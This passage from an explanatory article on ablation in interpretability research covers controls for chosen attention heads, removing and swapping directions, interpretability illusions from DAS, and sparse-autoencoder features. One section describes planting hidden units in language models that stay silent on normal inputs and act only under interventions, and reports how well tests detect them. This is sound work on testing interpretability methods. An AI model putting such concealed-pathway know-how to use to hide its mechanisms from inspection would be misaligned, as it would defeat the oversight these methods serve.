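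The mistake is easy to miss because zeroing after the multiplication also changes the model's predictions and produces what looks like a normal ranking. Some natural checks don't catch it. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026), which correctly zeroes heads before the multiplication, removes heads cumulatively in several orders and notes that all orders must reach the same score once every head is gone. Code with the mistake would pass that test too, because zeroing all 768 numbers after the multiplication also removes every head. Huang's code instead checks that, in the list of numbers entering the matrix, the chosen head's numbers become zero and no others change.

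### Floor and ceiling effects

GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right. Huang also tested it on sums of two numbers from 1 to 20, and it got none right. Accuracy is a poor measure of damage on both tasks. On the sums, it is already 0% and can't fall further, which is a floor effect. On copying, it falls only if the damage is large enough to make another word more likely than the right one.

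Log-probability avoids both problems because it changes whenever the model's probability for the right answer changes. On the copying task it averaged −0.83, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 44%. A fall of 0.41 would reduce this to about 29%. The right word could still be the model's top prediction, in which case accuracy would not change.

Ceiling effects can also create a false dissociation. If an ablation reduces the model's confidence equally on two tasks, accuracy may fall only on the one where the model was already close to making errors, as with image classes near a decision boundary. The sound model's perfect scores on classical music and jazz may have hidden such a loss of confidence.

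Even with a continuous measure, arithmetic is not a good comparison task, because GPT-2 small cannot add, so there is no ability for an ablation to preserve. The log-probability of the correct sum averaged −7.44, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.06%, so changes in it show only how the ablation affects a very unlikely answer. A task the model performs moderately well would give a more informative comparison.

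### Matched controls for selected heads

Picking the five heads out of 144 whose ablation does the most damage guarantees that they look important in the data used to pick them. Huang therefore split the 200 copying examples into two halves, chose the heads on one half and measured their effects on the other. The ranking of all 144 heads was nearly the same in both halves, with a rank correlation of 0.974, so random variation between examples had little effect on it. Both halves follow the same artificial pattern, however, and the ranking could differ on ordinary text.

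In the second half, removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 on average. Huang compared this with two kinds of control, each with 1,000 sets of five heads.

| Heads | Average effect | Range of the middle 90% of sets |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen heads | 0.412 | |
| Random heads from the whole model | 0.029 | −0.033 to 0.113 |
| Other heads from the same layers | 0.051 | 0.001 to 0.098 |

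No control set of either kind did as much damage as the chosen heads. Huang reports *p* = 0.001 for both comparisons. This is the lowest value possible with 1,000 control sets, because the formula adds one to both the number of control sets that match the result and the total number of control sets.

Matching by layer is important because three of the five heads are in the first layer and one is in the second. All later layers depend on these two, so removing almost any early component might do widespread damage, as it did in the image classifiers. Each matched set contained three other heads from the first layer and one from each of the two layers containing the remaining heads. The gap between 0.412 and 0.051 is too large for depth to be the main explanation.

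These controls support claim 1, that performance depends on the heads under this intervention. They don't address claim 2, because heads vital to every task would also pass them. To test specificity, Huang subtracted the effect on arithmetic from the effect on copying. The difference was 0.139. Removing a chosen head lowered the log-probability of the correct sum by about 0.27, two-thirds as much as for copying. Of the 1,000 random sets, 77 had a difference at least as large, which gives *p* = 0.078.

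Huang had committed in advance to one larger run, with 500 examples per task, and to reporting the result whatever it was. The chosen heads again did more damage than both kinds of control, but the difference between tasks shrank to 0.056. *p* rose to 0.274, meaning that more than a quarter of random sets were at least as specific to copying as the chosen heads. If the original difference had been real, more examples should have made the evidence for it clearer. Huang concludes that the specificity is not robust in GPT-2 small.

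The result was different in DistilGPT2, where removing a chosen head lowered the log-probability by 0.586 for copying and by only about 0.09 for arithmetic. No random set matched that difference. This is only weak evidence for claim 2 in the smaller model, because DistilGPT2 also gets every sum wrong. The chosen heads differ between the two models, so the result doesn't establish what the heads in GPT-2 small do.

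Claim 3 also remains open. Huang used only zero ablation and acknowledges that part of the effect may come from zero being an unusual value. Li and Janson's results, from a different task, suggest that this part could be large. The heads' positions are another reason for caution. Copying of this kind usually relies on induction heads, which use the output of a head in an earlier layer, so the three first-layer heads can't be induction heads. They may supply something that induction heads or most later components need. Huang doesn't claim that the five heads carry out the copying.

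Huang ablated the five heads one at a time, and the figure of 0.412 is the average across those ablations. Each control is averaged in the same way. The experiment therefore can't detect redundancy among the five heads, or heads whose importance appears only when others are missing.

### Two sets of heads with equal effects

The choice of replacement value is harder in models that write long answers. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, studied models that work through maths problems step by step. They compared a model's circuits before and after it learned to reason from a larger model's answers. They called heads that appeared only in the later circuits reasoning heads, and those that appeared only in the earlier circuits base-model heads.

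In a preliminary test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, replacing five reasoning heads with their averages lowered the score on AMC, a mathematics competition, from about 60 to about 50. Separately replacing five base-model heads had about the same effect. A researcher who had tested only the reasoning heads could easily have taken the loss as confirmation of their role.

Park and colleagues used zero ablation for their main experiments, partly because mean ablation barely distinguished the two groups. A better reason is that their prompts vary in length, subject and stage of reasoning, so an average over them may not be typical of any of them. But separating the groups more clearly does not make zero ablation more accurate, because the groups could differ in how much spoofing a zero causes. Park and colleagues therefore treat their results only as evidence of what happens when the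 heads are completely switched off.

Zeroing the base-model heads lowered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's AMC score more than zeroing the reasoning heads did, contrary to what the groups' names suggest. The score fell from 66.2 to 53.0 without the base-model heads and to 59.0 without the reasoning heads. In a 7-billion-parameter model, removing either group raised the score on AIME 2024, a harder competition, from 40.0 to 53.3. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, so the gain is four questions and could be partly chance.

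Zeroing a third group, heads from a circuit for trivia questions, reduced the smaller model's score to 0 on all four tests. This looks like a general breakdown. With every score at 0, the tests can't show whether the heads matter more to one ability than another, and a less disruptive replacement value or a continuous measure would be more informative. Ablating random sets of heads would also help interpret the preliminary result. If mean-ablating any five heads lowers scores by about ten points, the equal losses indicate only how sensitive the model is to disturbance.

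### When random heads matter more than the chosen ones

In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) found that random controls reversed the expected result in Geneformer, a transformer trained on the gene activity of millions of cells. Researchers have used attention between genes in such models as a sign that one gene regulates another. Kendiukhov ranked Geneformer's 324 heads by how well their attention matched known regulatory links, then zeroed the top-ranked "regulatory" heads.

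The test was to predict which genes change when an experimenter suppresses a given gene. The score is the probability of ranking a gene that changes above one that does not, so 0.5 is chance.

| Heads removed | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.704 |
| Top 5 regulatory | 0.704 |
| Top 20 regulatory | 0.703 |
| Top 50 regulatory | 0.701 |
| 20 random | 0.697 |

None of the losses from removing regulatory heads was statistically significant, while removing 20 random heads caused a significant but very small loss of 0.007. Kendiukhov checked that the ablations had changed the model's internal state. Removing regulatory heads changed the model's final outputs 23 times as much as removing the same number of random heads, so a failed intervention can't explain the lack of effect on the score.

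Kendiukhov concludes that the predictive information is spread redundantly across the network, but the heads' positions may offer another explanation. The starting score of 0.704 equals Kendiukhov's score from attention in layer 13 alone. If the ablation experiments also took their scores from that layer, removing heads from later layers could not have affected them. That would explain why removing all 18 heads in layer 14 left the score at exactly 0.704. Attention matched known regulatory links best in the late layers, so many of the top-ranked heads may come too late to affect the score, while a random set would include early heads that feed into layer 13. Comparing the regulatory heads with random heads from the same layers, as in Huang's second control, would help distinguish the two explanations.

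## Directions that change behaviour through pathways the intact network does not use

GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads to remove, but its residual stream contains infinitely many directions. A search over these directions can find one that changes the output by activating a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive. A large effect therefore doesn't show that the intact network uses the direction for the task.

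### Removing a direction and swapping its value

Let *h* be a list of activations and *u* a direction of length 1. The dot product *u*·*h* measures how much of *h* lies along *u*. To remove the direction, a researcher subtracts that part:

*h*′ = *h* − (*u*·*h*)*u*

For example, if *h* = (2, 1) and *u* = (0.6, 0.8), then *u*·*h* = 2 and ablating *u* gives *h*′ = (0.8, −0.6). This vector has no component along *u*, but its second activation is negative, which a ReLU unit cannot produce.

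In a swap, the researcher instead runs the model on two inputs with activations *a* and *b*, and gives the first input the value that the second has along *u*:

*a*′ = *a* + (*u*·*b* − *u*·*a*)*u*

A swap tests a more specific prediction than a removal does. If *u* carries the name in a sentence, the model should answer with the other sentence's name after a swap, whereas after a removal we can predict only that the model will get worse at something. The algebra is the same, because a removal is a swap in which *b* is all zeros.

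*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes removing a direction from a language model whose answers sometimes go wrong in a way the paper calls derailing. The experiment estimated the direction at layer 40 and removed it from all 80 layers, since later layers could otherwise write it back. In one run, 14 answers stopped derailing and 2 started, while in the other, 18 stopped and none started. Removing a random direction changed the wording of most answers but the derailing remained, so the effect was not just a reaction to any disturbance.

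### Removing what a probe can read

Researchers first used removal to find out whether a model relies on information that a probe can read from it. In *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from the text on both sides. For each grammatical property, they trained a linear probe on the final activations and removed the directions it used. They repeated both steps on what remained until no new probe did appreciably better than guessing the most common label.

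As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. The intact model predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Directions removed | Accuracy after removal | Accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of name | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
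| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

The control matters most for grammatical relations. BERT's activations have 768 dimensions, and the procedure removed 738 of them. Accuracy fell by 87 points, but removing random directions lowered it by 82, so only about 5 points of the drop are evidence that information about grammatical relations specifically matters. The evidence is much stronger for the 45 parts of speech, where the two drops differ by 44 points.

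Removing information about phrase boundaries from BERT's activations did not harm its predictions, although a probe could identify the starts of phrases 85% of the time. BERT evidently didn't need this information at this point in the model. The result depends slightly on the inputs. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word that BERT had to predict, removing phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%.

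The control removes the same number of random directions but does not match how much of the activation lies along them. If activations are much larger along the probe's directions, removing them changes the activations more, and some of the extra damage may come from the size of that change. A fairer control would remove directions along which activations are equally large.

Elazar and colleagues also tested whether they had removed more than the property. They gave the model the correct label for each word and retrained the final step. Accuracy recovered to 93% when they had removed the 45 parts of speech but only to 74% when they had removed grammatical relations, so removing grammatical relations had probably removed other information too.

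*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares two more recent methods that remove fewer directions. Mean projection removes one direction per class, running from the average of the other classes to the average of that class, so the 41 grammatical relations would need 41 directions instead of 738. LEACE provably removes everything a linear probe could use.

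All of these methods choose directions from the activations and their labels, without measuring the effect on the output. Methods that choose directions by their effect are more likely to find a hidden pathway.

### A direction made from two unrelated parts

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that swapping the activations' components along it between inputs changes the output in the way the researcher predicts. This works only if the inputs differ along the direction and later layers respond to it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, pointed out that two unrelated parts of a direction can each meet one of these conditions. The *disconnected* part varies with the input but can't affect the output, while the *dormant* part can affect the output but has nearly the same value on all ordinary inputs.

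Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units that copies its input *x* to its output:

*h* = (*x*, 0, *x*)

output = 2*h*₂ + *h*₃

Unit 3 carries *x* to the output. Unit 1 also equals *x*, but the output ignores it. Unit 2 would affect the output if it were active, but it is always 0. Now let *u* = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines units 1 and 2. Suppose that the input is 3 and a researcher swaps in the value along *u* from an input of 5:

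1. The two inputs differ by 2/√2 along *u*, so the swap adds (2/√2)*u*, which is (1, 1, 0).
2. The hidden activations change from (3, 0, 3) to (4, 1, 3).
3. The output becomes 2 × 1 + 3 = 5.

The network responds exactly as it would to an input of 5, although unit 3 still has the value 3. The inputs differ in unit 1, and moving along *u* transfers part of that difference to unit 2, which the output does read.

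A researcher who removes the same direction gets a misleading result. With an input of 3, removal gives (1.5, −1.5, 3) and an output of −3 + 3 = 0. The output is also 0 for every other input, as it is after removing unit 3. Removing unit 3 deletes the information, but removing *u* leaves it in place and adds a false signal that cancels it.

More generally, if the output is a weighted sum *w*·*h*, removing *u* lowers it by

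(*u*·*h*) × (*w*·*u*)

The first factor is how strongly the input activates the direction, and the second is how strongly the output depends on the direction. In the example, unit 1 supplies the first factor and unit 2 the second.

Two such networks side by side, one for task A and one for task B, would produce a perfect double dissociation. Removing the first network's false direction would abolish A and leave B intact, and removing the second's would do the reverse. The result would pass Davies's test, even though each network performs its task using only unit 3.

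Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 small. They used DAS to look for the signal indicating whether the repeated name came first or second, which the S-inhibition heads send to the name movers in the indirect object task. They searched two places between these groups of heads, the residual stream and an MLP block that contributes little to the task. The block's 3,072 units affect the rest of the model only through a matrix with 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected. The residual stream has no fully disconnected dimensions, so they treated the part that the name movers can't read as disconnected.

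| What they swapped | Fall in answer margin, MLP block | Fall in answer margin, residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

A fall of more than 100% means the model now prefers the wrong name on average. Removing the disconnected part of the direction in the MLP block eliminated most of that direction's effect, and swapping the whole block slightly improved the model's performance. The direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect after the same removal, and Makelov and colleagues regard it as genuine.

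### Whether the direction is unused or cancelled out

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom developed DAS, reject the word "illusion" for such results. They think these directions reflect how networks represent information.

They object that removing the disconnected part of a direction would also discredit unit 3 in the small network. The part of unit 3's direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along it has only 20% of the full effect if it is left at its reduced length. Rescaled to length 1, it has the full effect, but so does the corresponding part of the false direction, since both point along (0, 2, 1). So the check can't distinguish the two directions in a network with one output. It is more informative for the MLP block, which has 768 outputs.

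Wu and colleagues also point out that the small network can be described as computing *x* − *x* + *x*. It sends *x* to the output along *u*, −*x* along (1, −1, 0)/√2, and *x* through unit 3. On this description, the intact network does use *u*, but another direction cancels its contribution. Removing *u* leaves −*x* + *x* = 0.

No experiment on the small network can decide between these descriptions, because they describe the same calculation in different coordinates. Makelov and colleagues accept this, but argue that in GPT-2 strong contributions are unlikely to cancel almost exactly in block after block. When they replaced the block's weights with random numbers, they also found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is their best argument, because random weights cannot have been trained to use the direction.

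A researcher who wants to know what units 1 and 2 do doesn't need to resolve this dispute. Removing both units leaves the output at *x*, so on either description the pair contributes nothing overall, even though the loss from removing *u* alone would suggest otherwise.

Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak. Swapping along the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction. But this measure doesn't count changes that don't flip the answer. At the average margin of about 3.5, a 46.7% fall would reduce the odds of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Wu and colleagues' criticism of a second experiment is stronger. In that experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, and a direction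 trained this way may only produce one particular answer.

### Harmless and harmful departures

The small network's unit 2 is always 0 on ordinary inputs, so any other value puts the network in a state that ordinary inputs never produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that enough swaps will produce such states in almost any network.

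Suppose the values of two activations, measured from their averages, fill a disc of radius *r*. One natural state lies at the right edge, (*r*, 0), and another at the top, (0, *r*). Combining the first coordinate of one with the second coordinate of the other gives (*r*, *r*), which lies √2 × *r* from the centre, 41% beyond the edge. Points mixed in this way are certain to stay inside the shape only if it is a box aligned with the axes. Grant and colleagues also measured such departures in trained language models under three common intervention methods.

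Removal can take the state much further outside the disc than a swap can. If the disc has radius 1 and is centred at (10, 0), setting the first coordinate to zero puts the state at least 10 from the centre.

A departure is harmless if it does not affect later layers, as when their weights multiply it by zero. It is also harmless if the intervention changes a value from 5 to 2 and later layers respond only to whether that value is positive. Grant and colleagues call a departure pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway or changes behaviour in contexts nobody has tested.

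They illustrate a hidden pathway with four activations (*a*, *b*, *c*, *d*) that feed three units:

- unit 1 = ReLU(0.75*a* + 0.25*b* + 0.5*d* − 0.5)
- unit 2 = ReLU(*b* − 0.5)
- unit 3 = ReLU(*a* + *b* − *c* − *d*)

The input belongs to class A if the three units sum to more than zero, and to class B otherwise. Each class has two kinds of input, and unit 3 is inactive on all four kinds. The difference between the class averages is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The table shows the effects of adding this difference to class B inputs, as in the original example, and of removing its direction from all inputs.

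| Input | Sum in the intact network | After adding the difference | After removing the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, first kind: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | | 0.08 |
| A, second kind: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.50 | | 0.17 |
| B, first kind: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| B, second kind: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.17 |

Adding the difference turns both kinds of B into A. But for the first kind, the whole sum comes from unit 3, which no natural member of class A activates.

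Removing the direction never activates unit 3, so a direction can work through a hidden pathway under one kind of intervention but not another. After the removal, the network still recognises both kinds of A, but it puts the second kind of B in class A, because that input has a negative value along the direction and removing that value moves the input towards A. This would mislead a researcher into reporting a selective loss for class B, although the direction distinguishes the two classes.

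Grant and colleagues also add a third class and a context value to this network. The network classifies the altered input as A until the context value reaches 0.75 and then switches to the third class, while ordinary inputs wouldn't switch below 1. Tests that used only low context values wouldn't detect this kind of damage, so a loss could look selective when it isn't.

Whether a departure is harmful also depends on what the researcher claims. A hidden pathway undermines claim 3, that the direction plays this role in the intact network, but not claim 1, that performance depends on the direction under this intervention.

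### Planting hidden pathways in language models

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which interventions work through hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem by planting such pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia-1.4B, Pythia-6.9B and Qwen2.5-7B. They added units that respond only when activity along a chosen direction exceeds its highest value on any test prompt, so the models behaved normally until an intervention. They ran 1,405,500 interventions. The main tasks were choosing a verb that agrees with its subject and choosing between "he" and "she".

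Liu and Chen counted an intervention as a success through the wrong mechanism if it produced the predicted answer and the answer changed back when they switched the planted units off. They then tested whether various measures could distinguish these cases from the other successes. A measure scores 1 if it ranks every wrong-mechanism success above every genuine one, and a score of 0.5 is chance.

Distance from the nearest natural state did not reliably separate wrong-mechanism successes from genuine ones. It scored between 0.21 and 0.46 on the pronoun task and never more than 0.62 on either task. On the pronoun task, the wrong-mechanism successes were usually closer to natural states than the genuine ones. Liu and Chen suggest that this is because a small change can alter the decision through a planted pathway, while the model's own mechanism often needs a larger change.

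A test of later layers did better. Liu and Chen kept each later MLP unit within the range it has on natural inputs with the same answer, and measured how much of the answer margin disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual units outside their usual ranges. These scores are high partly because the test was designed to detect that kind of activity.

A pathway is harder for the test when it spreads its influence over 128 existing units and keeps each within its usual range, so that only the combination is unnatural. The test scored between 0.39 and 0.70 on such pathways in the three larger models. A version that first moves later activity towards natural combinations scored between 0.73 and 0.85 on both Pythia models and on Qwen's verb task, but remained near chance on pronouns in Qwen (0.48) and GPT-2 (0.57).

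Training a direction to change behaviour made the problem much worse. When Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with the more visible pathways, 81% to 100% of its successes on pronouns depended mainly on those pathways. On verbs, the share was at most 7% in GPT-2, probably because GPT-2's own signal for verbs was strong, but it reached 76% in Qwen. Penalising unnatural activity in later layers cut GPT-2's share on pronouns from at least 98.5% to under 5%.

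The results were more reassuring in the unmodified models, where at most 0.8% of successes from standard interventions relied heavily on units outside their usual ranges. Liu and Chen then barred DAS from the direction it would normally find and from the main direction of variation, which should force it towards any hidden pathways. In Pythia-6.9B, none of the 2,232 successes relied on out-of-range units. In Qwen2.5-7B, 49 of 154 successes on verbs did, as did 10 of 71 on pronouns. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because, without planted pathways, they can't confirm that the model never uses the mechanism.

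The low figures for GPT-2 and Pythia are weak evidence that hidden pathways are rare. In tests with planted pathways, the same measure detected 80% to 94% of the visible cases but at most 2.6% of those that stayed within range. It also covers only MLP units at the final token, so it misses any pathway that runs through attention.

### Comparing a direction with the whole state

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compared swaps along trained directions with swaps of the whole state at the same place. In one example, Qwen2.5-0.5B read a film review containing the word "cherished". Swapping the whole state at that word in layer 10 moved the answer about 10% as far as replacing the whole review did, even in the most favourable context. Swapping only along a direction trained with DAS at the same place moved it 86% as far. Most of this effect depended on changes in attention, since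 89% of it disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention weights at their original values.

The same pattern appeared in six small models, including GPT-2 small. Swapping the whole state had no clear effect in the predicted direction at 4,630 places, but swapping only along the DAS direction had such an effect at 4,300 of them. Most of these effects were small, but they show that an effect along a trained direction is poor evidence that the network uses that place for the task.

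Swapping one direction can have more effect than swapping the whole state, because the remaining directions may have the opposite effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that, for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular directions add up to the effect of swapping the whole state. In the network that copies *x*, the three effects are *x*, −*x* and *x*, which add up to *x*. Training that rewards a larger effect will favour a direction that excludes those with the opposite effect.

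### Selective loss after removing a direction

Most of this evidence comes from swaps. Tanyel and Ayvaz state that their figures don't apply to ablation, and none of Liu and Chen's interventions removes a direction. It is therefore unknown how often removing a direction changes behaviour through pathways the intact network does not use.

The algebra carries over to removals. If the output is a weighted sum, the effects of removing each perpendicular direction add up to the effect of removing the whole state, and removing one direction can do more damage than removing the whole state. In a network with thresholds, this is only an approximation. The approximation may be worse for removals than for swaps, since a state of zeros can be far from any state the network naturally produces.

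The closest evidence from a trained model comes from Makelov and colleagues, who looked for vectors *v* such that replacing *h* with *h* − (*v*·*h*)*v* in one MLP block would make GPT-2 XL state a chosen false fact. In layers 20 to 35, this closely matched the effect of ROME, a method that rewrites facts by editing weights. Without the disconnected part of *v*, the model's probability for the false fact hardly rose. However, the vectors could be longer than 1, so the subtraction could reverse the activation along *v*, which a true removal can't do. The experiment therefore shows only that an operation closely related to removal can depend on a disconnected part.

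Removals are safer than swaps in that they can't amplify a direction, which some interventions in the planted-pathway experiments did. But a swap has to produce one particular answer, whereas any disruption that makes the model fail counts as a loss. Requiring other tasks to survive rules out general disruption, but not a false direction like the one in the two side-by-side networks.

How the researcher chose the direction therefore matters. A difference between class averages comes from the data alone, so the method doesn't favour hidden pathways, although the direction may still damage overlapping features. A direction trained to abolish task A while sparing task B is more doubtful, because the training rewards a dissociation however it arises. Saha and colleagues used this kind of search to find the rotation that separated their two tasks. Comparing the result with random directions doesn't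 solve the problem, because random directions will rarely combine a strong disconnected part with a strong dormant one, and a false direction would therefore pass the control easily.

A better comparison is mean ablation of the whole component, which also removes any information along the direction. If ablating the component does less damage than removing the direction alone, the extra damage probably comes from the intervention itself. Self-repair complicates the comparison, because later components may compensate for losing a whole component but not for a distorted signal from it. The comparison is also useless for the residual stream, where replacing the whole state at every position would destroy every ability.

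Researchers could also adapt the test of later layers by removing the direction, keeping each later unit within its range on ordinary inputs, and checking whether the ability returns. In the network that copies *x*, holding unit 2 at its usual value of 0 restores the correct output after removal of the false direction, but not after removal of unit 3. If an ability returns in a language model, its loss depended on abnormal activity. If it stays lost, a hidden pathway is still possible, because the test would not detect one that runs through attention or keeps every unit within its usual range.

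## Removing learned features instead of neurons

Single units often serve several features, and a direction trained to change the output may do so through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. Some researchers conclude that ablation fails because it removes the wrong parts, and that removing the features a network uses would produce clean dissociations. Saha and colleagues' recurrent network fits this proposal, since its two tasks separated only after a rotation. But finding that rotation required knowing the two tasks in advance. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find features without that knowledge.

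### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, write its result as

*x* = *f*₁*v*₁ + *f*₂*v*₂ + … + *b* + *ε*

Here *x* is the list of activations at one place in the model, each *v* is a learned feature's direction, with length 1, and each *f* is the strength of the matching feature on the current input. The term *b* is the same for every input, and the error *ε* is whatever the other terms miss. Training reduces the error and penalises the strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. Researchers choose the number of learned features, called the dictionary size, in advance. It usually exceeds the number of dimensions in *x*, so that the dictionary can hold features in superposition. Marks and colleagues used 64 features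 per dimension.

To remove feature *i*, a researcher subtracts *f*ᵢ*v*ᵢ from *x*. As in the pentagon network, this does less damage to other features than removing the whole direction, but the researcher must know the feature's direction, sign and threshold. A sparse autoencoder estimates all three. Mueller notes that zero is a natural replacement value here because it is a learned feature's default.

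If the researcher sets *f*ᵢ to zero and passes on only the reconstruction, the model loses both the feature and the reconstruction error *ε*. Suppose the intact model scores 90%, the full reconstruction 80%, and the reconstruction without the feature 78%. Removing the feature lowers the score by 2 points, but comparing the result with the intact model would attribute all 12 points to the feature. Marks and colleagues keep the error as a separate term, so they can remove a feature without removing the error. Other researchers subtract the loss caused by reconstruction alone, so they measure the feature's effect in a model that reconstruction has already slightly damaged.

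Even a small reconstruction error can contain information the model needs. In Marks and colleagues' autoencoders, the error made up 1% to 15% of the variance in the activations, yet leaving out the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar result for GPT-4. When researchers replaced one layer's activations with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training.

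### Separating gender from profession

Marks and colleagues first looked for the features that the smallest Pythia model uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. They kept a chosen set of features and error terms and replaced everything else from the third layer onwards with averages. Fewer than 100 features and error terms preserved most of the model's performance, while it took about 1,500 neurons to preserve half of it. They counted coordinates of the residual stream and of the outputs of attention layers and MLP blocks as neurons. The comparison may therefore underrate the units inside MLP blocks, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) argues that a few neurons can suffice too.

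Their best evidence for a dissociation comes from a classifier that used the same model to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. In the training data, all the professors were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by detecting gender. The test set had equal numbers of men and women in each profession.

Marks and colleagues found 67 features that contributed to the classifier's answers. They read the texts that activated each feature and the words it promoted, judged 55 features irrelevant to profession, and set those to zero. For two comparisons, they used the balanced test labels to pick the 55 features and the 55 neurons with the most effect on gender.

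| Classifier | Answers matching profession | Answers matching gender |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 61.9% | 87.4% |
| Without 55 features judged irrelevant | 88.5% | 54.0% |
| Without 55 features chosen by effect | 88.5% | 54.3% |
| Without 55 neurons chosen by effect | 75.5% | 73.2% |

The two columns score the same answers, one against profession and the other against gender, so they don't measure separate abilities. For a male nurse or a female professor, an answer that matches gender must be wrong about profession, so a loss in one column is a gain in the other. The totals imply that accuracy on these conflicting biographies rose from 24.5% to 84.5%, while accuracy on the others fell from 99.3% to 92.5%. The classifier had stopped relying on gender and could still use profession. But it never had to report gender, so the result doesn't show that the model lost that information.

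This supports claims 1 and 2 for the set of 55 features: the classifier's use of gender depends on them, and its use of profession mostly does not. It does not show what any single feature does.

### Small losses in an aircraft classifier

Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, removed features one at a time from a convolutional classifier that identifies 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. The classifier's last feature layer divides the image into a grid of 49 locations, and a sparse autoencoder learned 8,192 features from the activations at those locations. Sharma picked eight features that seemed to respond to recognisable parts, such as landing gear or cockpits, and tested each on the 50 image locations that activated it most.

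| What Sharma removed | Fall in the true class's logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| The feature, at its most active location | 0.007 | 0% |
| The feature, at all 49 locations | 0.098 | 0% |
| A random feature, at all 49 locations | 0.000 | 0% |
| Image detail, by blurring the location and its neighbours | 4.503 | 22.0% |
| Image detail, by blurring a random region of equal size | 1.074 | 4.5% |

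The figures for features exclude the damage from reconstruction. Removing the feature at a single location has a tiny effect, partly because the classifier next averages all 49 locations, which divides any change at one of them by 49. Removing the feature everywhere did 14 times as much damage, but that would lower the odds of the right class against another by only about 9%, if the other class's logit stayed the same.

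Backup by later parts of the network can hardly explain such small losses, because only the averaging and the final classification step follow this layer. More likely, each feature supplies a small share of the evidence, as Sharma also concludes. Removing groups of related features, which Sharma proposes as a next step, would test this. The blurring results don't test it, because blurring a region affects every feature there and every earlier layer.

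Removing random features is a weak control. Most learned features are inactive at any given location, so removing a random one will usually change nothing. Removing other features that are equally active on the same image would be a fairer comparison.

The features' labels are also uncertain. One of the two "landing gear" features also responds to engines, and its 50 strongest activations all come from Boeing 737s. If removing it harmed only the 737 class, a researcher could not tell whether the network had lost a feature for an aircraft part or one for recognizing 737s. The evidence supports claim 1 for a few features, with very small effects.

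### Overlapping effects in a single-cell model

A feature can influence later features without visibly affecting the output. Mueller examined a feature in Pythia that helps predict the next item in a numbered list. It receives input from features in earlier layers that detect single numbers, then lists of numbers, then increasing sequences. The original circuit from Marks and colleagues omitted some of these because they had searched for features that affect the output.

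Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, directly measured how removing features from Geneformer, a gene-activity model, affects features in later layers. Removing one feature from layer 5 noticeably changed an average of 343 features in three later layers, about 2.5% of the features in those layers' dictionaries. Eight of the 20 features with the widest effects matched no known biological process, so researchers who study only features they can name will miss some of the most influential ones.

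Kendiukhov also removed features in threes, one each from layers 0, 5 and 11, usually all related to the same biological process. The measure was the change in features at layer 17:

ratio = size of the joint effect ÷ sum of the sizes of the three separate effects

The ratio averaged 0.59, and a companion study found 0.74 for pairs. Kendiukhov takes this as evidence of redundancy that deepens as more features are removed. Other arrangements could produce it too, as three features with effects of size 1 show:

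| Arrangement | Sum of separate effects | Joint effect | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each contributes independently | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Each acts only through the next | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Two raise the target and one lowers it | 3 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Any one is enough | 0 | 1 | No limit |

With backups like those in the last row, joint removal does more damage than the separate effects suggest, as it did for the name movers and their backups. Kendiukhov found such an excess in only 0.14% of cases. A ratio below 1 fits a chain better than backups, particularly because the three features came from successively later layers. The ratio could also fall below 1 without any interaction, if some effects have opposite signs. The one set that combined different biological processes had a similar ratio, 0.56, so the overlap doesn't seem specific to features with related functions.

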